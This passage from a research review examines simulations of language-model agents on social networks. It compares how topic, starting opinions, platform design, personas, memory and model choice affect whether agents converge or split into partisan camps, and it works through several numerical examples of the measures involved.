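The correlation between the first two columns is about 0.94, but agents in all four coalitions replied to their own side too rarely. Centre-Left agents sent a larger share of their replies to the Right than the Right's own agents did. The agents hardly sorted by coalition, probably because a random feed showed everyone much the same posts.

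Composta and colleagues attribute the weak match partly to short runs and unrealistic starting networks. Agents almost never unfollowed anyone, so a network that began fully connected was unlikely to split.

### Agents that split into camps

Thousands of agents polarised in a simulation by Piao, Lu and colleagues (*Emergence of human-like polarization among large language model agents*, 2025). The agents ran mainly on ChatGPT, and their personas consisted only of an opinion on a five-point scale from left to right. They gave reasons for their opinions, chose whom to talk to, tried to persuade one another, and updated their own views.

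At the start, 40% of agents were neutral. By the end, 22.5% were neutral on which party to support, 5.1% on banning abortion and 0.4% on gun control. Agents also increasingly talked to their own side, and these conversations eventually made up 48.5% to 88.3% of the total. According to Composta and colleagues' summary of the study, the agents converged on factual questions, such as whether the Earth is flat.

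The model's political leaning also affected the outcome. The left-leaning camp was larger at first, because right-leaning agents sometimes switched sides even after talking to an agent who agreed with them, while left-leaning agents did not. When Piao and colleagues then made agents check that what they wrote was consistent with their current position, and rewrite it if not, the two camps became about equal in size, but the population still polarised.

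The researchers conclude that interaction, not the model's bias, caused the polarisation. Their check makes a one-sided bias a less likely explanation, but it involves telling agents to stick to their positions, which might help preserve camps once they form. The study also had no matched human groups for comparison.

Other simulations have also produced growing division, including the one by Wang and colleagues. *Polarization of Autonomous Generative AI Agents Under Echo Chambers* (2024) found that agents in echo chambers became more extreme, whereas Taubenfeld and colleagues' Republican agents became less extreme when they debated each other.

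Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026), in *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations*, tested how much the network determines the outcome. Their 100 agents discussed whether a ship is still the same ship once every part has been replaced. Each agent initially either strongly agreed or strongly disagreed that it is. The researchers varied the sizes of the two groups and the network's homophily, from ties only between groups to ties only within them. In each exchange, an agent could accept an argument and move one step closer to the other agent, reject it and move one step away, or ignore it.

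With equal groups, Llama 3.2 agents moved towards agreeing with the statement, while Gemma 3 agents stayed split roughly 50–50 at every level of homophily. The Llama 3.2 agents shifted within about 20 rounds when there were many ties between the groups.

The Gemma agents began to change their opinions only when the prompt included their neighbours' opinions. They then shifted towards agreement if there were many ties between groups, but remained split if there were ties only within groups.

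In one condition, 90% of Llama's agents started out strongly disagreeing, and the prompt told agents their neighbours' opinions. Agreement still became the most common view at every level of homophily except the highest, so the agents weren't simply following the majority.

The experiment began with equal groups at opposite ends of the scale, where opinions are as far apart as they can be, so it could show division lasting or shrinking but not growing. An agent at the end of the scale also stays there if it rejects an argument. Gemma's agents may therefore have kept their opinions because they ignored the other side or because they kept rejecting it.

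### Topic and starting opinions

| Study | Topic | Starting opinions | Could ties change? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chuang and colleagues | Factual | Evenly spread | No | Converged |
| Taubenfeld and colleagues | Political | Opposed parties | No | Converged |
| Probine and colleagues | Political | Several mixes | No | Moved towards a shared view |
| Composta and colleagues | Political | Set by coalition | Yes, but unfollowing was rare | Moved towards neutral |
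| Cau and colleagues | Philosophical | Two extremes | No | Depended on the model and network |
| Piao and colleagues | Political | 40% neutral | Yes | Split into camps |

Differences in topic explain some of the disagreement between studies. Language models consistently answer that the Earth is not flat, so agents discussing that question can converge on that answer. But agents also converged in most of the political simulations in the table, and when the topic was gun control, they reached a shared view in Probine and colleagues' runs but split into two camps in Piao and colleagues'.

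The same final opinions can also count as convergence or polarisation, depending on where the agents started. Suppose half the agents end at -1 and half at +1, which gives a variance of 1. If they started evenly split between -2 and +2, the variance has fallen from 4 and they have converged. If 40% started at 0 and the rest were evenly split between -1 and +1, the variance has risen from 0.6 and they have polarised.

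Piao and colleagues' agents began closer to the middle than those in several other studies, so they had more room to move apart. That makes polarisation easier to detect, but it doesn't explain why neutral agents left the middle instead of pulling the others towards it.

### How a network can split while opinions converge

Simulations also differ in what can change. In Chang and colleagues' study, agents kept the same party throughout, so the study could show division in the agents' ties but not convergence in their opinions. Most of the studies in the table instead fixed the ties and let opinions change. The two kinds of study can therefore reach opposite conclusions without contradicting each other.

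In this example, both opinions and ties change. Eight agents form two camps of four, one with opinions of +0.9 and the other with opinions of -0.9. Each agent has two ties within its camp and one to the other camp. In each round, every agent moves halfway towards the average opinion of its contacts. After each round, two ties between the camps disappear and one new tie forms inside each camp, so every agent still has three ties.

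In the first round, an agent at +0.9 has contacts at +0.9, +0.9 and -0.9, which average 0.3, so it moves to 0.6. In the second round, half the agents in each camp have no contacts in the other camp and stay where they are. The others move from 0.6 to 0.4, or from -0.6 to -0.4.

| | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average opinion of each camp | ±0.9 | ±0.6 | ±0.5 |
| Variance of opinions | 0.81 | 0.36 | 0.26 |
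| Ties between camps | 4 of 12 | 2 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Modularity (Q) | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

The variance of opinions falls by two-thirds while modularity triples. If the agents kept averaging their opinions, the camps would stay at +0.5 and -0.5, because no ties connect them. Language-model agents might continue to converge even without those ties, since Chuang and colleagues' agents drifted towards the same view without any contact.

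A simulation could therefore exaggerate structural division while understating opinion polarisation. The evidence on friendship choices suggests the first and the DEBATE comparison suggests the second, but they come from different simulations.

Letting agents choose their contacts may also help opinions to polarise, because an agent that talks mostly to its own side hears fewer reasons to moderate. This could explain why Piao and colleagues' agents split over gun control while Probine and colleagues' agents, who saw random posts from a fixed set of neighbours, did not. But changing the ties in an already polarised network had little effect in Piao and colleagues' simulation, and making individual agents more open to other opinions worked better. Agents could also change their ties in Gu and colleagues' vaccine simulation, yet GPT-4o Mini's communities moved closer together.

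### Does assistant training cause the convergence?

After a language model learns to predict text, developers train it to be a helpful and accurate assistant, often using human ratings of its answers. Many researchers suspect that this training makes agents too agreeable to act as committed partisans. *Digital Pantheon* (2026) describes the resulting pull towards conformity as "fatal to sustained partisanship".

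Assistant training does not always make agents' opinions converge. ChatGPT and Gemma 3 both had this training, yet Piao and colleagues' ChatGPT agents formed lasting camps, and Cau and colleagues' Gemma 3 agents kept their camps for 100 rounds.

The training could also make agents converge without making them agreeable. Chuang and colleagues found that their agents rejected false claims more strongly than they accepted true ones, and suggest that models learn to do this in training. Training can also give a model political leanings, which its agents share regardless of their personas.

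Agents that are merely agreeable should move towards whomever they are talking to and not move at all when alone, whereas agents with a shared leaning should move towards the same view whether or not they talk to anyone. The drift in Chuang and colleagues' control condition and the tiny influence of neighbours on Llama 3.1 both favour a shared leaning. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) also reports that agents from some model families move outside the range of the group's initial opinions, which they couldn't do by compromising with each other.

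Agreeableness probably plays some part with other models. In Cau and colleagues' study, Gemma agents changed their opinions only after learning what their neighbours thought, which looks like conformity. But *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (2026) describes an earlier study in which debating agents converged because of an imbalance between accepting and rejecting arguments, not because of sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with others to please them).

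These studies don't isolate assistant training as the cause. Chuang and colleagues' 2023 study used only models that had already had it, and Probine and colleagues also used instruction-tuned models. A direct test would run the same simulation with a model before and after assistant training. In DEBATE, further training on human conversations reduced the excess convergence, which suggests that assistant training may be responsible. But the further training also showed the models how people behave in these discussions, so it might have helped whatever the original cause was.

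### Run length and population size

Composta and colleagues leave open whether their agents would have polarised in a longer simulation. A lack of time seems unlikely to explain why opinions didn't polarise, because in other simulations the direction of change was usually visible early. Taubenfeld and colleagues' agents changed most in the first round of debate, and Piao and colleagues' agents had moved away from their initial distribution within ten rounds.

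The agents in Composta and colleagues' Italian network had barely begun to unfollow each other after 21 days, so the network may have needed longer to divide. In *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics*, Hashemi and Macy analysed a year of activity by about 32,000 agents on Chirper.ai, a social network for language models, and found both homophily and social influence. But Chirper.ai also differed in size and design, so the comparison can't show that a longer run would have divided the Italian network.

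Population size is another possible cause. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2026) found that interaction can strengthen a model's biases, create new ones or reverse its individual preferences, and that these effects don't change steadily with the number of agents. Chuang and colleagues used ten agents and got similar results with twenty, while Piao and colleagues used thousands. A consensus among ten or twenty agents may therefore not predict what thousands running on the same model would do.

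## Could the division be a real effect of how platforms work?

When agents divide a network, the cause could be the language model, but it could also be the platform's rules. If following, reposting and leaving groups also separate real people, a divided simulation may be accurate. Some of the best evidence for this comes from a simulation without a language model, so its result can't depend on a model's training data.

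### Segregation without language models

*Echo chambers can emerge without algorithmic personalization or a preference for homogeneity* (Törnberg, 2026) simulates 2,000 users, each with one of two fixed opinions, who start in 20 online communities at random. On each turn, a user meets ten random members of its community and moves to another community at random if too few of them share its opinion. No algorithm decides what users see, and users don't seek out like-minded company.

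The communities stay mixed if users leave only when none of the ten agrees with them, but segregate almost completely if users also leave when just one agrees. In an evenly mixed community, the chance that nobody agrees is about 0.1%, and the chance that at most one person agrees is about 1.1%. Over the 50 turns that an average user gets, the chance of leaving at least once is therefore about 5% under the first rule and 42% under the second. Each departure leaves the remaining users who share the leaver's opinion more outnumbered, so more of them leave too.

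Adding an algorithm that showed users more people who shared their views could reduce segregation, because fewer users became dissatisfied enough to leave. Törnberg also checked the model's main assumption against comments from 2007 to 2015 on r/MensRights, a Reddit community. Users whose language was further from the community's norm were more likely to leave. This fits the model but doesn't show that departures made the community one-sided.

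The network also affects what language-model agents do. In *Emergence of polarization in networks of large language model agents*, agents clustered by opinion when they organised their own network, but one camp came to dominate when the network was random or static.

Törnberg's model shows only that departures can divide people, though, not how much of the division on real platforms they cause.

### A platform with posts, reposts and follows

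In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) looked for a similar effect with language-model agents. They built a platform for 500 agents, mainly running on GPT-4o mini, and ran it five times for 10,000 steps. The personas came from respondents to a US election survey and included their party, ideology, religion and interests. A language model added jobs and hobbies and wrote a biography for each agent.

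At each step, one random agent can write a post about a news story, repost something or follow another agent. Its timeline shows five posts from accounts it follows and five from accounts it doesn't. Posts with many reposts are more likely to be among the second five, so the basic platform isn't quite free of recommendation algorithms, although Larooij and Törnberg describe the results as arising without them.

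Larooij and Törnberg measured partisan sorting with the E–I index, which is the number of ties between groups minus the number within groups, divided by the total. It runs from -1, when all ties stay within groups, to 1, when all ties cross between them. The average was -0.84, so only about 8% of ties crossed party lines. Among Halberstam and Knight's Twitter users, 20% to 33% did, so the agents were probably more divided than even that unusually partisan group. However, Larooij and Törnberg weren't trying to match a particular human value.

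Attention was also very unequal. The top 10% of agents had 75–80% of all followers, and 10% of posts received 90% of reposts. The Gini coefficient, which ranges from 0 for equal shares to nearly 1 when one account has everything, was 0.83 for followers and 0.94 for reposts.

The evidence that extreme agents had more influence is much weaker. The correlation between an agent's partisanship and its number of followers averaged 0.11, which means partisanship accounted for about 1% of the variation in follower counts. In one of the five runs, the correlation was only 0.01. Runs with Llama 3.2 and DeepSeek-R1 produced the same general patterns as those with GPT-4o mini.

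### Six attempts to fix the platform

Larooij and Törnberg then tested six interventions, again with five runs each. Four changed which strangers' posts appeared on timelines, and two hid information from the agents.

| Intervention | Change to the platform | Followers of top agent | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 203 | – |
| Chronological | Newest strangers' posts first | 56 | Much more equal attention, but more influence for extreme agents |
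| Downplay dominant | Priority for posts with few reposts | 132 | Somewhat more equal attention |
| Boost other party | Priority for posts from political opponents | 188 | Little change |
| Bridging | Priority for posts that show empathy and reasoning | 168 | Slightly less sorting, less influence for extreme agents, more unequal attention |
| Hide statistics | No follower or repost counts | 190 | More following and reposting, similar division |
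| Hide biographies | No biographies when choosing whom to follow | 192 | Little change |

The chronological feed is the clearest evidence that the platform's rules matter. It lowered the Gini coefficient from 0.83 to 0.51 for followers and from 0.94 to 0.73 for reposts, even though the agents were the same. The basic platform shows popular posts more often, which makes them more popular still, and the chronological feed removes this feedback. But it didn't reduce partisan sorting, so the preference for popular posts can't be the main cause of the partisan clusters.

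Only bridging noticeably reduced the sorting. The E–I index moved from -0.84 to -0.74, as cross-party ties rose from about 8% to 13% of the total. One of the five runs without any intervention also scored -0.74, and the standard deviation across those runs was about 0.06. The effect may well be real, but five runs are enough for only a rough estimate of its size.

Sorting did not fall sharply when biographies were hidden, which suggests that agents weren't simply picking accounts whose profiles indicated the same party. However, agents could still see one another's posts, which often reveal a person's politics just as clearly.

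### Does reposting create the clusters?

Larooij and Törnberg attribute the division to reposts, which determine whom agents discover. An agent sees a stranger's post when someone it follows reposts it, and may then follow the stranger. If agents mostly repost their own side, their followers mostly discover accounts on that side. Following those accounts brings more partisan reposts, which lead to more ties of the same kind.

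This process can turn a mild preference into strong separation. Suppose agents are twice as likely to follow a stranger from their own party as one from the other. If they see equal numbers of both, two-thirds of their new ties will be within their party. If nine in ten of the strangers they see are from their own party, the share rises to 95%. The corresponding E–I indices are -0.33 and -0.89, so the same preference could produce a fairly mixed network or one more divided than Larooij and Törnberg's.

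Halberstam and Knight found in their retweet data that people repost selectively, so the proposed cycle could operate on real platforms. This is the strongest argument for taking the simulation seriously.

But the experiment doesn't show that the cycle caused the agents' clusters, because none of the six interventions removed reposting. A strong preference for their own party would be enough to produce the clusters without reposting. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, agents running on GPT-4o formed no cross-party friendships, even though they had no feed, posts or reposts. If GPT-4o mini has a similar preference, Larooij and Törnberg's agents would form partisan clusters on almost any platform that let them choose whom to follow.

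The failure of most interventions doesn't settle the matter either. Larooij and Törnberg suggest that the problems come from the basic design of social media, which small changes to the feed leave intact. But the interventions would also fail if the agents had a fixed partisan preference. A more informative experiment would stop reposts from introducing users to strangers and change nothing else. If the clusters remained, reposting couldn't be their main cause.

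### Has the model already read about echo chambers?

Reproducing a known pattern is evidence that a simulation is accurate only if an inaccurate one would probably have failed to reproduce it. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about echo chambers, and the personas specify which party each agent belongs to. Agents that merely act out a stereotype of partisan behaviour could therefore produce the expected clusters.

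In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) make a similar criticism of an experiment by Ariel Flint Ashery and colleagues, in which pairs of agents earned points for choosing the same word. Whole populations eventually settled on one word, which Flint Ashery and colleagues interpreted as a social convention emerging spontaneously. Barrie and Törnberg argue that the models may have recognised a well-known game and reproduced its published result. They described the game to 14 models, ten times each. Most recognised the type of game and knew that repeating a successful choice was the best move, and many also predicted that the players would converge.

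In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) argue that this knowledge can't explain their results. When asked whether the game involved one opponent or a whole population, the models always answered one opponent. If each pair had kept its first successful word, different pairs would have stuck with different words and the population wouldn't have agreed. Agents that just repeated the winning move also wouldn't have abandoned an established convention, but small groups of agents committed to another word could overturn one, and some Llama 3.1 70B populations switched words without any such group.

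This reply is convincing for the word game, because models can't learn from the research literature which arbitrary word should win. It is less convincing for the partisan clusters on Larooij and Törnberg's platform. The models were trained on many descriptions of Republicans who prefer Republicans and Democrats who prefer Democrats, and an agent can reproduce those preferences without recognising the term "echo chamber". The unequal attention is harder to explain as a pattern copied from training text, since no single agent controls how followers are distributed and a change to the feed greatly reduced the inequality.

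In *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (2025), Larooij and Törnberg warn that data leakage is a serious risk when researchers validate a simulation by matching well-known social patterns. Of the 35 studies they reviewed, most used a single run, and 15 relied entirely on subjective checks, such as whether the behaviour looked plausible. Their own platform experiment used five runs and three models, but the main evidence for its realism is still its resemblance to known patterns. They call its findings a starting point for further research, not definitive conclusions.

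### A year on Chirper.ai

Agents on Chirper.ai have more freedom than those on Larooij and Törnberg's platform. They remember their past actions and can search the web, reply, like and dislike posts, and follow or unfollow one another. Hashemi and Macy studied 7 million English posts that about 32,000 of these agents wrote between April 2023 and May 2024. Most agents began with a backstory describing their personality, but 4,805 had none.

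The agents followed others who wrote about similar things. On average, their posts were 1.91 times as similar to posts from accounts they followed as to posts from other accounts. The similarity between connected agents also rose about sixfold in a year, including among agents without a backstory, while agents' posts moved away from their backstories.

Hashemi and Macy see this as evidence of social influence, but they call their study descriptive, not causal. The agents could all have been drifting towards a common style. Their posts became increasingly easy for an AI-text detector to identify, which would fit such a drift. Comparing connected agents with unconnected ones over the same months would help separate the two explanations.

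The comparison with human networks gives mixed results:

| Measure | Chirper.ai | Human networks |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-group ratio, by ideology | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| Same-group ratio, by ideology | 1.23 | 1.40 |
| Assortativity by ideology | 0.13 | 0.58 |
| Lopsidedness of contacts | 0.78 | 0.33–0.42 |
| Assortativity by toxicity | 0.064 | 0.125–0.150 |

The agents appear more ideologically divided than people on the cross-group ratio and lopsidedness, but less divided on the same-group ratio and assortativity. Much of this conflict between the measures comes from the unequal size of the two sides. Hashemi and Macy based the ideological measures on 1,988 agents with clear political leanings, of whom 1,678 were liberal and 310 conservative.

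When 84% of the population is liberal, an agent that follows others at random will usually have mostly liberal contacts. A network with no sorting would score about 0.69, so most of the 0.78 is not evidence of echo chambers. But the same imbalance limits the same-group ratio to at most 1.36, even if no ties cross between the sides, so the agents could not have matched the human value of 1.40.

The cross-group ratio and assortativity also disagree because the ratio compares the network with random pairs of agents, while assortativity allows for the number of ties each agent has. The two values are compatible if conservative agents had roughly a third as many ties as liberal ones. In that case, few ties crossed between the sides mainly because conservatives had few ties of any kind. Assortativity would then be the better measure of sorting by ideology, and its value of 0.13 suggests that the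 sorting was weak.

About 31% of agents wrote at least one toxic post, but toxic and non-toxic agents were less separated than toxic and non-toxic people are. Even this weak separation is uncertain. When Hashemi and Macy counted only agents with at least four toxic posts as toxic, assortativity rose to 0.10, but the cross-group ratio was 1.66, which would mean more ties between the groups than chance would produce.

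The overall network resembled human ones in some respects. About 43% of follows were mutual, which is similar to the share in human networks, and a few accounts had very many followers. But an unusually large number of agents had between 10 and 25 ties, and the average path between agents was about as short as in a random network.

Agents also disagreed about whether humans are good or bad, a topic that doesn't divide human social networks in the same way. Their average attitudes formed two clusters, one very positive and one very negative. The hashtag #AIRights spread to 1,833 agents, while #KillAllHumans reached 91.

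### What agent-only platforms can show

Moltbook, like Chirper.ai, is a social network for AI agents. *Structural Divergence Between the Moltbook AI‐Agent Network and Human Social Networks* finds that its structure differs from that of human networks. That difference alone doesn't show whether Moltbook's agents are more or less divided by opinion than people are.

These platforms are useful for studying how agents interact with each other. Chirper.ai shows that agents can keep forming connections with similar agents for months without a researcher choosing which agents they could connect with. This matters to anyone who expects large numbers of agents to interact online.

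Chirper.ai's agents aren't copies of particular people or a sample of any country's population. If they are more liberal than American voters, or argue more about AI rights, that isn't an error in the way it would be for agents built from survey respondents. Without matched people for comparison, we also can't meaningfully measure how far the agents overstate or understate division. Even if a study found extreme division on Chirper.ai, we couldn't conclude from it whether simulations of Twitter users exaggerate.

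### How a wrong baseline distorts the test of a remedy

Researchers who test remedies sometimes argue that a simulation can be useful even if its baseline is wrong. In *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026) say that the simplifications in their feeds affect the absolute amount of engagement more than the differences between conditions, because every condition shares them. That may be true in their case, but an exaggerated baseline can change which remedy looks best.

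Suppose 25% of ties in a real network cross party lines, while the simulation starts with 8%. Remedy A recommends new accounts and turns five of every 100 ties from same-party to cross-party. Remedy B has existing cross-party contacts introduce users to their friends, which increases the number of cross-party ties by 30%. The total number of ties stays the same.

| | Cross-party ties in simulation | Cross-party ties in reality |
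|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 8% | 25% |
| Remedy A | 13% | 30% |
| Remedy B | 10.4% | 32.5% |

Remedy A is more effective than Remedy B in the simulation but less effective in reality, even though each remedy works in exactly the same way in both. The simulation also overstates A's effect, because A raises cross-party ties by 63% there but by only 20% in reality.

If the baseline simulation exaggerates division, a remedy can also reach too few agents. Suppose everyone follows seven accounts and, within each population, every tie has the same independent chance of crossing party lines. A remedy that relies on cross-party contacts would then miss the 56% of agents who follow nobody from the other party, but only 13% of real users.

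This weakens Larooij and Törnberg's argument that their results are upper bounds. They made each intervention more extreme than a real platform probably would, so they expect its real effect to be smaller. But this follows only if people respond no more strongly than the agents do. If the agents are more partisan than people, boosting posts from the other party could work better on a real platform than it did in the simulation.

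Li and colleagues' own experiment shows how a very low baseline can inflate a result. They gave 13,835 agents feeds of 40 real tweets and tested ways to increase engagement with reliable news. Without an intervention, the agents averaged only 0.027 likes, comments, reposts or follows on news per step. Adding two news posts to the feed raised this to 0.227, more than eight times the baseline. Putting the two posts at or near the top raised it to 1.618, about 60 times the baseline.

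Li and colleagues compared the added posts with a YouTube experiment by Yu and colleagues, in which people were shown more news. News rose by 16.3 percentage points as a share of what people watched. As a share of agents' engagement, it rose by only 6.6 points when two posts were added and 11.0 points when four were added. Li and colleagues then divided each of these increases by the increase in the share of news shown, which gave 1.36 for people, 1.33 for agents with two added posts and 1.11 for agents with four.

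This agreement is less impressive than it looks. An agent that picked posts at random would score 1, because its engagement with news would rise in exact proportion to the amount of news in its feed. The result for two added posts is close to the human value, but the result for four is closer to the random agent's score than to the human value.

Moving news to the top of the feed was the remedy that worked best, but no comparable experiment exists with people. In the unmodified feed, 70% of agents' engagement went to the first three of the 40 posts, and the top post got the same amount of engagement whether or not it was news. People also pay more attention to the top of a feed, but they scroll through it, while an agent receives all 40 posts in one prompt. Part of the 60-fold increase may therefore come from how language models process long prompts.

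## How much of the division comes from the model, the persona and the prompt?

The model, the persona and the prompt can each determine whether a simulation ends up divided. In the clearest experiment so far, deleting a few partisan sentences from the personas raised the share of cross-party ties from almost nothing to about the level of a real political network. Changing the language model or one line of instructions can affect opinions just as much.

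### Deleting partisan sentences from personas

Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026), in *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, reused Larooij and Törnberg's platform. They kept the feed, the news stories and the possible actions the same and changed only the personas. To build these, they drew respondents at random from the 2020 ANES election survey and turned each answer into a sentence. One agent, for example, is a married 32-year-old data analyst from California who likes wine tasting. Her persona also contains three kinds of partisan statement:

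- whom she loves (including Democrats, scientists and journalists) and hates (including Donald Trump and the NRA)
- her party ("You are a strong Democrat")
- her vote ("You voted for Joe Biden in 2020")

The loves and hates come from respondents' ratings of parties, organisations and movements on a scale from 0 to 100. A rating of 90 or more becomes "love" and a rating of 10 or less becomes "hate". Ratings in between produce no statement, so the conversion keeps only a respondent's strongest feelings.

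Michailidis and colleagues removed the three kinds of statement one after another. Even the barest personas included the agent's ideology, such as "slightly liberal", and the issues most important to it, so every version contained political information.

| Statements removed | Gap in feelings towards the two parties | Cross-party ties |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 points larger than in the survey | Almost none |
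| Loves and hates | About the same as in the survey | Almost none |
| Loves, hates and party | Smaller than in the survey | Near the benchmark for Republicans |
| All three | Smaller than in the survey | Near the benchmark for both parties |

The benchmark is 21.5%, the share of cross-party ties that Gopal and colleagues found in a Twitter network of about 4,000 US state legislators. The main results come from ten runs per version, each with 500 GPT-4o mini agents over 5,000 steps. The pattern was similar with three other models, including GPT-5.4 mini, and with a chronological feed.

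Before the simulation began, the agents reported their feelings in a questionnaire, where those with full personas almost uniformly described their own party as intelligent, honest and generous, and the other as hypocritical, selfish and mean. No agent had yet read a post, so the platform can't have caused this exaggeration.

No version matched people on everything. Without the loves and hates, the agents' feelings were about right, but their network was still almost completely segregated. Once enough was deleted for the network to look realistic, the agents were milder partisans than the people they represented. Two errors may be cancelling out here, because real respondents know which party they belong to. Michailidis and colleagues therefore recommend using such deletions to measure how much a result depends on the persona, not to find the correct persona.

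With all three kinds of statement removed, 46.0% of Democratic agents and 22.4% of Republican agents said they would follow someone from the other party. Michailidis and colleagues compare these figures with the 33% and 20% from Halberstam and Knight's Twitter data, but the Twitter figures are the percentage of followed accounts that belonged to the other party, not the percentage of users willing to follow such accounts. If agents met equal numbers from each party and followed everyone from their own, about 32% and 18% of the accounts they followed would be from the other party. The agents may therefore be closer to the Twitter users than they appear from the raw percentages.

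Deleting the partisan statements only from the agents' public biographies barely changed the network. Hiding the biographies had also made little difference in Larooij and Törnberg's experiment. Agents apparently sort mostly because of what their own personas contain.

### How a label becomes a stereotype

A language model continues a text in a way that fits what came before. The phrase "strong Democrat" appears mostly in writing about politics, so a partisan continuation fits it best. A real strong Democrat may spend the evening reading about football, but the survey doesn't capture this because interviewers ask everyone for a position on every question, whether or not the respondent cares about it. In a persona, each answer becomes an instruction that applies all the time.

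Michailidis and colleagues call this a possible explanation, and their evidence is indirect. They added "You love soccer" to half the personas and "You hate soccer" to the other half. Political division didn't change, so the extra detail hadn't diluted the agents' politics. As they removed political statements, agents sorted more by soccer, though never as strongly as by party. This fits the idea that the remaining statements matter more when others are removed. But one sentence about soccer is little to set against a persona full of political statements. The interests that a model invented for Chang and colleagues' personas wouldn't have offset the politics any better, since many were themselves political stereotypes.

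Giving agents real posting histories, rather than only a political label, can make the caricature worse. In *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents*, Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues (2025) simulated 1,186 X users who had posted about the 2024 US presidential election. Each agent replied to the same tweets as the user it represented. In one condition, the prompt gave only the user's political leaning. In the other, it gave the user's nickname, biography and a sample of past tweets.

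When the prompt gave only a user's political leaning, DeepSeek wrote Republican replies for Republican users about 45% of the time, compared with 95% when the prompt included past tweets. For users whom the researchers had classified as neutral, the share of neutral replies fell from 71% to 13%. Across the models, the more detailed prompts generally made agents more consistent with their users' politics, but also more extreme and more toxic, especially when the users leaned right.

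These results seem to contradict the idea that short labels cause stereotypes, since the shortest personas produced the least partisan agents. The amount of political content in a persona may matter more than its length. The tweets in Nudo and colleagues' dataset were all related to the election, so an agent that read them learned little about the rest of the user's life. A history that included recipes and holiday photos might have had a different effect.

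Removing politics from the persona doesn't guarantee accuracy either. In *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026) gave two small models up to eight demographic facts about real Americans, such as age, income and religion, but not party. They compared the models' answers to 31 survey questions with those the same models gave without a persona. The personas brought no clear overall improvement. Most answers changed little, but the personas added large errors on a few questions and for some small groups.

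Personality can also change how far apart agents' opinions end up. *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* describes simulations in which 100 agents running on Llama 3.1 8B discussed contested topics, including gun control. When all five personality traits were at medium levels, the final variance in opinions on gun control, on a scale from -3 to 3, averaged 1.34. Raising only agreeableness cut the variance to 0.30, while raising only neuroticism increased it to 2.71. In one typical run with each setting, 98 of the 100 agreeable agents ended up on the same side, and the neurotic agents split 51 to 49.

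The same study varied how much agents differed in personality while keeping the average personality the same. Societies with more varied personalities had a wider spread of opinions but less separation into camps. The difference in separation is partly arithmetic, because when nearly all agents are on one side, nearly every tie joins agents who agree. The results show that personality descriptions affect division, but not which description is realistic, because none of the figures has a human equivalent.

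### Taking one echo-chamber simulation apart

The echo chambers in Wang and colleagues' simulation could have come partly from the like-minded feed, the daily memory summaries and the prompt, which reminded agents of their previous belief whenever they updated it. The simulation used 50 GPT-4o mini agents on small-world, scale-free (where a few hubs have most of the ties) and random networks.

*EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations* rebuilt the simulation so that each part could be changed separately. Its measure of local agreement is Wang and colleagues' neighbour correlation (NCI), which is positive when agents tend to agree with their neighbours and negative when they tend to disagree.

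The rebuilt version reproduced the original best on the scale-free network. NCI rose by 0.579, compared with 0.670 in Wang and colleagues' paper, and the variance of beliefs rose by 0.590, compared with 0.584. On the random network, the variance rose about half as much as in the original (0.460 against 0.936). Wang and colleagues' own code also gave different numbers when the EASE team ran it, so part of the mismatch probably comes from chance or changes to the model behind the API.

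The team then replaced the direct exchange of opinions with a Twitter-like platform, where agents could post, reply, repost and like. They tried two models, two memory designs, and prompts with and without the reminder of the agent's earlier belief, with five runs of each combination:

| Model | Memory | Reminder | Variance of beliefs | NCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Daily summaries | Yes | 2.990 | 0.411 |
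| GPT-4o mini | Daily summaries | No | 2.695 | 0.295 |
| GPT-4o mini | Simple | Yes | 2.641 | 0.193 |
| GPT-4o mini | Simple | No | 2.391 | 0.120 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Daily summaries | Yes | 2.605 | -0.110 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Daily summaries | No | 2.485 | -0.114 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Simple | Yes | 2.437 | 0.034 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Simple | No | 2.298 | 0.033 |

The reported changes imply that the agents began with a variance of 2.13 and an NCI of about -0.20, so they initially disagreed with their neighbours slightly more than chance would predict. With Qwen, NCI rose by about 0.09 to -0.110, so the negative final value doesn't mean that its agents turned against their neighbours. The rise is within the margin of ±0.14 that the paper gives for this version. With GPT-4o mini and the same memory and reminder, NCI rose by 0.61.

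How much each component matters depends on the measure. On average across the table, the variance rose by 0.22 with GPT-4o mini instead of Qwen, by 0.25 with daily summaries, and by 0.20 with the reminder. Changing the model made a difference of 0.29 to NCI, compared with 0.03 for memory and 0.05 for the reminder.

The average effect of memory is tiny because opposite effects in different models offset each other. Daily summaries raised NCI by about 0.2 with GPT-4o mini but lowered it by about 0.15 with Qwen. A researcher who tested only one of these models would therefore conclude that elaborate memory strengthens or weakens echo chambers depending on the model chosen. Any figure for memory's share of the division needs to specify which model the agents use.

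The comparison of feeds used the earlier set-up, in which GPT-4o mini agents exchanged opinions directly on the scale-free network:

| Neighbours shown | Variance of beliefs | NCI |
|---|---|---|
| Similar beliefs | 2.722 | 0.382 |
| Random | 2.431 | 0.447 |
| Opposing beliefs | 1.796 | 0.412 |

Showing opposing beliefs reduced the variance below its starting value of 2.13 but didn't reduce NCI. The differences in NCI are small for five runs each, so the feed seems to have made little difference to it. As a correlation, NCI doesn't depend on how far apart opinions are. If every agent's belief moved halfway to the middle, the variance would fall by three-quarters and NCI would stay the same.

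Wang and colleagues' like-minded feed therefore doesn't explain the local agreement. It explains only some of the polarisation, because the variance also rose when agents saw random neighbours. Neither paper compares the agents with matched people, so these experiments show what changes the division but not which setting is most realistic.

### Six models in the same discussion

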